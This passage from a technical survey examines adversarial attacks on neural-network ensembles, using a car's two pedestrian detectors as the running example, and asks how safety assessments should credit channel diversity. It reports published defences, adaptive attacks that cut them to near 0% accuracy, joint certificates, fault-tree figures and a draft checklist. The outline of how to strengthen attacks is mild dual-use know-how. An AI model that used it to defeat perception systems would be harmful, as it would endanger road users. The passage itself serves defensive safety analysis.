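| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, both penalties | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

When training aimed only for perpendicular gradients, the ensemble withstood more than half of the one-step attacks but none of the 50-step attacks, even when those had half the budget. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have concluded that the smoothness penalty made the ensemble worse.

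The full method held up best against the stronger attack. On handwritten digits, it kept 85.1% accuracy against a 50-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 38 levels. But its accuracy fell to 1.4% against the strongest setting of an attack that looks for the smallest total change instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

### Collaborative training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, start from adversarial training of the whole ensemble. At each step they build adversarial examples against the averaged output and train every member on them. They then give extra weight to pictures on which the other members disagree, because on those pictures the member in training can decide the outcome. In an ensemble of three, member a minimises

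$$\ell_a(\tilde x) + \lambda\, e^{\lambda |h_b(x) - h_c(x)|}\,|f_a(x) - y|^2 + \mu\, e^{\mu |h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\,|f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)|^2$$

where x̃ is the adversarial version of picture x, y is the correct label, f_a is member a's output, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give to the correct category. The second term protects ordinary accuracy, and the third keeps the member's output stable under attack. The exponential factors equal 1 when the other two members agree and grow as they diverge.

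On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks classified 85.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With a perturbation budget of about 8 levels, it classified 51.8% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With λ and μ set to favour ordinary accuracy, the figures were 89.1% and 46.7%. On CIFAR-100, the first setting gave 59.9% and 27.7%.

### Attackers who know the defence

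An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen published defences, including ADP. For ADP, the researchers used the network weights and test code that Pang and colleagues released, and kept the budget at 2.5 levels. They began with the published attack and strengthened it step by step.

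| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a heavily altered picture and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The stronger attack on adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) exploited little that was specific to ADP. The attack in the original evaluation took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so it could use the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. Most of the protection claimed for ADP came from stopping that attack too early.

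Two other ensembles in the same study also failed. In one, each member answered a different yes-or-no question about the category, and the combined answers formed a code meant to correct individual errors. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5% at 8 levels. In the other, three networks that stored their numbers with different precision took a majority vote. Attacking the average of the three networks' probabilities instead of the vote reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

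In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences against attackers who did not have the weights, as might be true of outsiders attacking a car. The attackers could submit pictures and use the defence's final answers as labels to train a surrogate. They held between 1% and 100% of the original training pictures, depending on the test. ADP did about as well as an undefended network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

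The defence with the best result on CIFAR-10 gives each network a differently transformed version of the picture, rather than explicitly training the networks to differ. It keeps the transformations secret and rejects the picture unless all the networks agree. With eight networks, it improved accuracy under the strongest attack by 66.7 percentage points. However, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 17 points, so a car that stopped at every rejection would stop far too often. The improvement under attack is consistent with the *AdROD* experiments, in which varying the input transformation reduced transfer between detectors that differed only in their weights.

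### Low transfer in an ensemble that still fails

The pair of linear models with perpendicular gradients had a T of zero and a J of 100%. DVERGE similarly has a transfer rate of only 3% to 6% but low accuracy under direct attack, because an attack on the whole ensemble searches for changes that harm several members at once.

Suppose that N members have perpendicular gradients of equal length. An attack along the sum of the gradients has 1/√N of the effect on each member that a direct attack of the same size would have. To harm every member as much as a direct attack would harm one, the attacker therefore needs a change √N times as large. This factor is about 1.7 for three members and 2.2 for five. Since a change far below the usual budgets can fool an ordinary network, this increase is often too small to stop the attack.

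Adam and Speciel measure the room left for a joint attack as the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence in the right answer at once. For two members whose gradients are at an angle θ (in radians), the share is (π − θ)/2π, or a quarter if the gradients are perpendicular. For N independently trained networks it is about 1/2^N, which is one direction in eight for three networks and one in 32 for five. A random disturbance is therefore unlikely to harm all the members, but an attacker can calculate the direction instead of relying on chance.

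One measure of shared weakness is the rate at which an attack fools all members at once, divided by the product of its success rates against each member. The ratio is 1 if the members fail independently. Even then, an attack that fools each of three members 90% of the time (an invented figure) fools all three 73% of the time. In safety engineering, multiplying failure probabilities gives a very low joint probability because each one is small, but the members' failure probabilities are not small under direct attack.

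A low share of directions that harm every network is weak evidence, by itself, that an ensemble resists attacks. Three identical copies of an adversarially trained network score worse on this measure than three different ordinary networks, because half of all directions harm all the copies. Adam and Speciel would still not be surprised if the copies resisted attacks better.

### Proving that no input defeats every member

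Attack experiments cannot show that an ensemble is safe, because a better attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that no change to a given image within a given perturbation budget produces a wrong answer. The proof works by bounding every score the network could give within that budget and checking that the correct category always scores highest.

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extended such proofs to several networks. It calls an ensemble unanimity-robust for a picture if no change within the budget makes all the members choose the same wrong category. If the ensemble also rejects any picture on which its members disagree, no such change can make it give a wrong answer.

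The simplest way to prove that no single small change to a picture fools every network is to certify each network separately, since one safe member is enough. But this gives no proof for pictures on which every member can be fooled, each by a different change. To cover some of these cases, Jonas and Evans joined the members into one larger network whose last layer averages their scores, and certified the larger network. If every member scored the same wrong category above the correct one, the average would too, so a proof for the average rules out a shared wrong answer. The members could still all be wrong if their answers were not all the same, but this cannot happen when there are only two possible answers, as in pedestrian detection.

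Tests of the method used handwritten digits, five-layer networks and a perturbation budget of about 25 levels. Each member of an ensemble specialised in resisting attacks on certain digits.

| Ensemble | Pictures with a proof for the average | Error on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained to protect all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two specialists | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five specialists | 85.3% | 1.7% |
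| Ten specialists | 85.6% | 1.5% |

Most of this gain did not need the joint proof. With ten specialists, separate proofs covered 85.4% of the pictures, 0.2 percentage points less than the joint proof. For a picture of a 3, the protection comes mainly from the one member trained to defend 3s. This illustrates the limit that J cannot exceed the success rate against the most resistant channel. Specialists are of little use under majority voting. With five of them, Jonas and Evans could prove almost nothing about the vote from separate proofs.

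Requiring all ten specialists to agree cut the error on ordinary pictures to 0.1%, but it also made the ensemble reject 9.7% of them. An exact proof method, which does not overestimate the range of possible scores, was practical only for networks of two or three simple layers, and it ran past its 240-second limit on some pictures. Jonas and Evans acknowledged that their methods could not yet scale beyond tiny models. The certificates also cover only changes of a limited size to each pixel, so they do not guarantee protection against a sticker.

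### Protection with and without the weights

Li and colleagues also retested the earlier methods with adversarial training added. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the weights and has a budget of about 8 levels.

| Training method | Ordinary pictures | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
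| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Adversarial training of the ensemble, no added terms | 85.5% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| Collaborative training | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

ADP fell to 0% at 2.5 levels without adversarial training but keeps 36% here at three times that budget. Adversarial training probably accounts for nearly all of the difference. The row without added terms is the most informative. It comes from Li and colleagues' test of which parts of their own method matter, and it scores higher than all four older methods against the 20-step attack. Collaborative training adds about three points. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Li and colleagues trained the older methods with different settings, including a single optimiser shared by all members for ADP, GAL and TRS.

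Changing the architecture contributed little. When Li and colleagues replaced the three identical networks with ResNets of three different depths, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 51.8% to about 53%. ResNets of different depths are much more alike than a convolutional network and a transformer, so the result doesn't show how much a larger difference would add.

All five methods also require one team to train the networks together, because each network's training depends on the outputs or gradients of the others. A car maker could not use them on detectors from two suppliers unless the suppliers shared their weights. The detectors would then have the same development team and training data, which are both coupling factors. On the IEC checklist, the example car would lose its two points for separate designers, which would lower its score from 71 to 69 and double its β to 2%, even though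 its resistance to transferred attacks might have improved.

Training networks to differ helps most clearly against attackers who have to build their examples on a surrogate with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues found that combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher accuracy on ordinary pictures and more resistance to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less resistance to attackers with the weights and a larger budget. They explain that a network has limited capacity, so features learned in order to differ from the other members leave less room for robust ones. A car maker who expects the weights to stay secret might accept this trade-off, but anyone who buys the car may be able to extract them.

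## How much credit diversity can earn against an attacker

An assessor of the car with two pedestrian detectors eventually has to choose a value for J, the share of attacks that make both detectors miss the same person. The IEC checklist does not supply one, and the experiments with specially trained networks gave results that depended heavily on the attacker. Engineers and researchers who have faced this question, or a similar one about software, have given four answers:

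- Give no credit for diversity, and assume that any attack defeats every channel, so J is 1.
- Measure J under a stated *threat model*, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and give as much credit as the result supports.
- Give credit only to a channel that is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- Leave attacks out of the safety calculation, and require the security team to keep successful ones below a stated rate.

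### Attacks and hardware failures in one fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several branches can each cause the event alone, their rates add. Here the unwanted event is that neither channel responds to a person in the road. All the values in the table are assumed.

| Branch | Assumed values | Joint failures per hour |
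|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Each channel fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour; β is 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ordinary pictures | The car has to brake for somebody once in 1,000 hours; both detectors miss the person on 100 such demands in a million | 10⁻⁷ |
| Attacks | The car meets an attack 10⁻⁵ times per hour; J is 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Attacks cause 150 times as many joint failures as hardware does. The two branches would match only if J fell to 0.2% or attacks became as rare as one in 15 million hours. At these rates, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about 120 joint failures a year from attacks, four from ordinary pictures and fewer than one from hardware. The hardware rate alone would meet the limit for the third of IEC's four safety integrity levels, which is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, but the total rate would meet only the limit for the lowest level.

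Raising β in a single branch cannot cover attacks if the channel's failure rate excludes them. To get 3 × 10⁻⁶ joint failures per hour from a channel that fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, β would have to be about 300%, but β is a fraction of one channel's failures and cannot exceed 100%. Adding the attacks to the channel's own failure rate gives a possible value, but a misleading one, because β then depends on how often people attack cars as much as on how the car maker designed this one. If half of all attacks fool a given channel, that channel fails 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and β is 50%. If attacks then became ten times rarer, β for the same two channels would drop to 21%.

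Keeping the branches separate also shows which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the hardware β, which might take better shielding and separate boards, lowers the total by 0.3%.

The standard models of common-cause failure rest on assumptions that an attacker violates. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) studies a family of models that includes the usual ones in safety assessment. In these models, shocks arrive at random times and the components are interchangeable, so if a shock disables two components out of ten, every pair is equally likely to be the one that fails. These assumptions are reasonable for power surges, but an attacker chooses when to attack and targets the channels that are easiest to defeat together.

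### Assuming that every attack succeeds

The best argument for setting J to 1 is that testing gives only a lower bound on J, set by the most successful attack the testers tried. The ensemble that kept 48% accuracy in its published evaluation fell to 0% when other researchers attacked it more patiently. Littlewood and Strigini report that security specialists commonly consider redundancy without diversity useless against deliberate attack, and doubt the value of diversity. Langner, a firm that sells tools for analysing the security of industrial plants, criticises safety engineers for often stopping their analysis once they have shown that no single failure can cause a disaster. An attacker has a strong incentive to make several components fail together, because the design assumes that they won't.

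The nuclear industry has used a similar rule for software. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, describe 2021 guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry body. Analysts assume that a software common-cause failure disables a whole safety system with probability 1, then calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. Bao and colleagues object that this can hide real safety margins and distort comparisons between risks.

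Their objection also applies to the car. With J at 1, the attack branch comes to 10⁻⁵ per hour whether the second channel is a copy of the first network or a radar rule that would be much harder to fool, so the car maker gets no credit for choosing the better pair. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the sceptics by arguing that the value of redundancy depends on the threat, and that rough probabilities are useful because they can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions.

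Setting J to 1 is therefore a sensible starting point for a pair that nobody has attacked jointly, but a poor permanent rule.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, take nearly the opposite view. They propose running several different AI models and acting only on what a large enough group of them agrees on. In distributed computing, a system of 3f + 1 computers can tolerate f that behave arbitrarily or maliciously, so four models would tolerate one bad one. They recommend models with different architectures, training data and suppliers so that the models do not share faults.

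The guarantee holds only while no more than f models are wrong, and the proposal includes no estimate of how often that is true. An altered scene that transfers between models can make most of them wrong at once. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a harmless plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is the right result if the object is a bag, but if it is a person whom an attacker has disguised, the vote overrules the only module that was right.

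### Measuring J

A car maker that wants credit for its second detector can try to earn it by testing. A useful result would have the form "J is at most 5% for printed patterns of up to half a square metre, made by someone who does not have the networks' weights". The claim should include these conditions because J changes with them. For instance, the misshapen cone made by Cao and colleagues fooled camera and lidar together less often when its dents had to be smaller. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) models a one-out-of-two system in which a successful attack creates new inputs on which a channel fails. In this model, coordinated attacks on both channels could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks on each.

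The arithmetic of testing is simple when no attempt succeeds. If testers make n independent attempts and none defeats both detectors, they can be 95% confident that J is below the value p that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,500 attempts, p is 0.2%, the value at which attacks and hardware contribute equally in the fault tree. One success among them would raise the bound to 0.32%, and the testers would then need about 2,400 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it back to 0.2%.

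These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in attack tests they rarely are. Suppose testers try 15 patterns in 100 scenes each. If a pattern that works in one scene works in nearly all of them, the 1,500 attempts give little more information than 15 would, and the bound on J is 18%.

A larger problem is that the bound covers only the attacks the testers tried. If one attacker in 20 uses a method the testers did not think of, and it always works, J is at least 5%, however many tests they ran. In ordinary reliability testing, engineers avoid this problem by sampling from real use. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to support claims of about one failure in 10,000 demands this way, provided that testers select cases with exactly the probabilities found in operation. Attacks have no fixed probabilities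 for testers to copy, and attackers can change their methods after reading the test report.

Physical tests need a control as well. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart indoors, they placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart. The object detector often labelled the whole panel "bed", probably because of the white space around the printed car. Testers running an attack in that room would have counted many of these errors as successes. They can avoid this by also presenting the unaltered object at every position, as Cao and colleagues did with a normal cone.

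The result also applies only to the software versions tested, since retraining can change which errors the channels share. A car maker that updates its detectors several times a year would have to repeat the joint test each time or give up the credit.

### Choosing the surrogates for a test

An attacker without the networks' weights builds the attack on surrogates, and testers have to guess which ones. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel argue that testing can never cover all the possibilities, because nobody can list every attack and surrogate or map where the weak points of different networks overlap. They support this partly with a proof that a problem in fitting a classifier to data with outliers is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. That support is weak, because the proof concerns training on bad data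 and doesn't show that testing a finished network is equally hard. Their conclusion still holds for testing, since any test only samples the attacks somebody has thought of. A certificate that no input within the budget defeats every channel would also cover the untested attacks, but such proofs work only for very small networks so far.

Cox and Bunzel therefore suggest choosing surrogates that are likely to have different weak points. Testers would use at least three, and preferably five or more, including at least one that is very similar to the target (a CKA score of 0.55 or more) and one that is very different (0.35 or less). A regression model would then estimate risk from the results, but Cox and Bunzel did not test the proposal.

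Mixing surrogates is good advice, because attacks on two near-copies largely repeat the same test. Choosing them by CKA is harder to defend, since the evidence for it comes from Klause and Bunzel's comparison of 20 networks, which found no consistent relationship between CKA and transfer. The thresholds are also hard to meet. Similarity scores in that comparison ran from 0.32 to 0.57, so only pairs near the two ends qualify, and a particular detector may have no suitable surrogate at either end.

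The method also picks surrogates for one target, whereas J depends on inputs that defeat both detectors. A network that is only moderately similar to each detector may be the best surrogate for attacking both.

Measured attack results are a better guide than a similarity score. Testers could gather the kinds of surrogate that worked best for Awad and colleagues and for Zou and colleagues, including smaller relatives of both detectors, and search for one input change that fools every surrogate.

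### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby analysed pairs of channels in which channel A is complex and certain to fail occasionally, while channel B is so simple that it might never fail. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main shutdown system contains about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

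They call channel B perfect if it would never fail, however long it operated. Nobody can be certain of that, so the assessor estimates the probability that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. They then show that

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect})$$

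The multiplication is valid here because B is either perfect on all demands or not, so A's failure on one demand gives no information about whether B is perfect. It isn't valid for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be linked, for example because both teams might have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, so the bound becomes approximately C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). With values they consider plausible, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

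If an attacker chooses the input, the probability that A fails could be close to 1, because the attacker looks for inputs that defeat it. The step that allowed multiplication is also in doubt, since an attacker who knows of a flaw in B will pick inputs that exploit it. But the bound still holds if the assessor sets P(A fails) to 1, because the assumption about an imperfect B was already the worst case. The bound becomes C plus the probability that B is imperfect, or about 1% with the same figures.

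Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* offers another way to handle doubts about such a pair, and it weakens in the same way. If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. Under attack, the claim about A gives no assurance, so the assessor can be only 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

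A bound of 1% is still far below most measured values of J, and it covers attacks that nobody has tried. In the fault tree, it would reduce the attack branch from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Matching the hardware branch would require a bound of 0.2%, which is within the 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ range that Littlewood and Rushby find credible for the probability of imperfection.

Against an attacker, the argument requires B to be truly perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is too small to matter in practice. That works for ordinary demands, but if even one input defeats such a channel, an attacker can look for it and use it repeatedly.

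For the car, the natural candidate for B is the rule to brake when the radar receives a strong enough echo from the road ahead. Engineers could plausibly prove that the software applies this rule correctly to every possible radar reading, but they cannot prove that every person in the road produces a strong enough echo.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difference with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the displays went blank as the pilots tried to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. How well a monitored quantity reflects the real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

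An attacker would therefore leave the software alone and interfere with the echo. If 2% of attackers can hide a person from both the radar and the camera, J is about 3%, the sum of that 2% and the 1% chance of a software flaw. Verification still helps, because testers are left with a single physical question about radar echoes instead of having to search all possible pictures for weaknesses, as they would with two neural networks. Bloomfield and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their work on automated vehicles, where they consider some form of trusted checker essential for a high level of safety.

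### Leaving attacks to the security team

Safety documents often exclude attacks from their scope. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by experts from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists robustness among seven main challenges for certifying learned components but excludes cybersecurity. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for communication between industrial machines, requires users of its safety specification to carry out a separate threat and risk analysis. The specification can be applied only if the risk from malicious attacks has been adequately reduced. Compliance tests do not check security, because the underlying mechanisms are assumed to provide enough of it.

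This division is sensible if the security team knows how much protection the safety case relies on, but neither document gives a number. For the car, the safety team could require that attacks defeat both detectors no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the same rate as the hardware. With J at 0.3, the security team would have to keep attacks down to one in 15 million hours. It can protect the car's update service, but it can't stop people from putting up posters beside the road. Its only practical way to meet the requirement is to lower J, so somebody still has to measure J, and under this requirement that is the security team's job.

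The requirement needs more than a single average rate, because attacks do not arrive steadily. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. Suppose that a working pattern appears online and attacks on the fleet of 100,000 cars become a hundred times more frequent. With J still at 0.3, the fleet would have about 33 joint failures a day, compared with fewer than one a year from hardware. The requirement therefore also needs to limit how long the car maker may take to detect a new attack and respond, for instance by updating the software or restricting automated driving.

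### A nuclear precedent for a β beyond hardware

Bao and colleagues provide a precedent for extending the checklist method to causes other than hardware failure. They analysed a digital reactor shutdown system in which eight processors, two in each of four divisions, run the same software to compare plant readings with safety limits. For hardware, they used Humphreys's scoring scheme, in which β stops at 30%. For software, they made a second table in which β can reach 99.9%. They also raised the combined weight of redundancy, diversity and separation from 27% of the maximum score for hardware to 48% for software.

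| Processors that fail together | Hardware β | Software β |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4.5% | 42.9% |
| The two in one division | 12.3% | 56.8% |

The software values add up to 99.7%, so almost every software failure affects more than one processor. Hardware and software failures are separate events in the same fault tree, each with its own probability. Bao and colleagues had no failure data for the software, so they estimated its failure probability from the likelihood of human error during development.

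The attack branch in the car's fault tree also needs its own base rate, its own questions and a scale that goes up to 100%.

The numbers are less persuasive. Bao and colleagues expected a high β because the processors lacked diversity, and adjusted the table so that it could produce one. They call the result a preliminary solution. The table also gives an odd result for a second group of processors in the same system. These run the same software on the same inputs, so their software should nearly always fail together, yet the method treats 43% of their software failures as affecting only one processor. The analysis also leaves out attackers, who would make estimation even harder.

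### Questions for a checklist of learned channels

A checklist for neural networks could include questions about the properties that affect joint failure under attack. The table gives a draft, with the evidence for each question.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can at least one channel resist attacks within the stated budget by itself? | Strong. J cannot exceed the success rate of the best attack on that channel. |
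| Have testers searched for a single input that defeats all the channels? | Strong. Yang and colleagues found very low transfer in an ensemble that still failed under direct attack, and Cao and colleagues fooled camera and lidar with one object. |
| Can outsiders obtain either network or a close relative? | Strong. Nasr and colleagues fooled Gmail's file classifier with its public weights, and the same kind of attack worked much less often on a retrained copy. |
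| Did the channels learn from the same data, or from similar data? | Good. Ilyas and colleagues traced transferable weaknesses to patterns in the data. Separate samples may not be enough, because Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks trained on different halves of a dataset. |
| Did the channels start from the same pretrained model, or do they share parts of a design? | Moderate. The effect depended on the attack in a study of deepfake detectors. |
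| What does the system do when the channels disagree? | Mixed. Rejecting pictures on which networks disagree helped in the tests of Mahmood and colleagues, but reduced ordinary accuracy by 17 points. It doesn't help when both detectors miss the same person. |
| Has any channel changed since the last joint test? | Indirect. Bloomfield and colleagues showed that retraining creates new errors, but only on ordinary inputs. |
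| Do the channels have different architectures? | Weak. In the tests of Awad and colleagues, the benefit shrank when the attacker used a better surrogate. |

Awarding points for each answer and adding them up, as IEC does, would be a mistake. Points for separate designers and different architectures could offset a shared pretrained model, even though an attacker needs only one weakness common to both channels. Littlewood and Strigini criticise a similar confusion in security research, where one team declared its system immune to common-mode failures because it supported different programming languages and platforms. That support shows that the designers intended diversity, but it doesn't show how well the diversity works.

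The answers would be more useful for deciding which tests the car maker has to run and whether their results count. If nobody has searched for a joint attack, J stays at 1. If both detectors were derived from one public model, that model has to be among the surrogates. If an attacker can buy the car and extract the weights, the testers should have the weights too. A change to either detector invalidates the earlier result. The assessor would then take the number in the fault tree from the upper confidence limit of the joint test, and record the budget and the list of attacks beside it.

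The 72 networks that Awad and colleagues prepared form 2,556 pairs. To test whether any of the answers deserve numerical weight, researchers could take a large sample of these pairs, attack both networks in each pair jointly with the same methods and budgets, and check which answers predict J.
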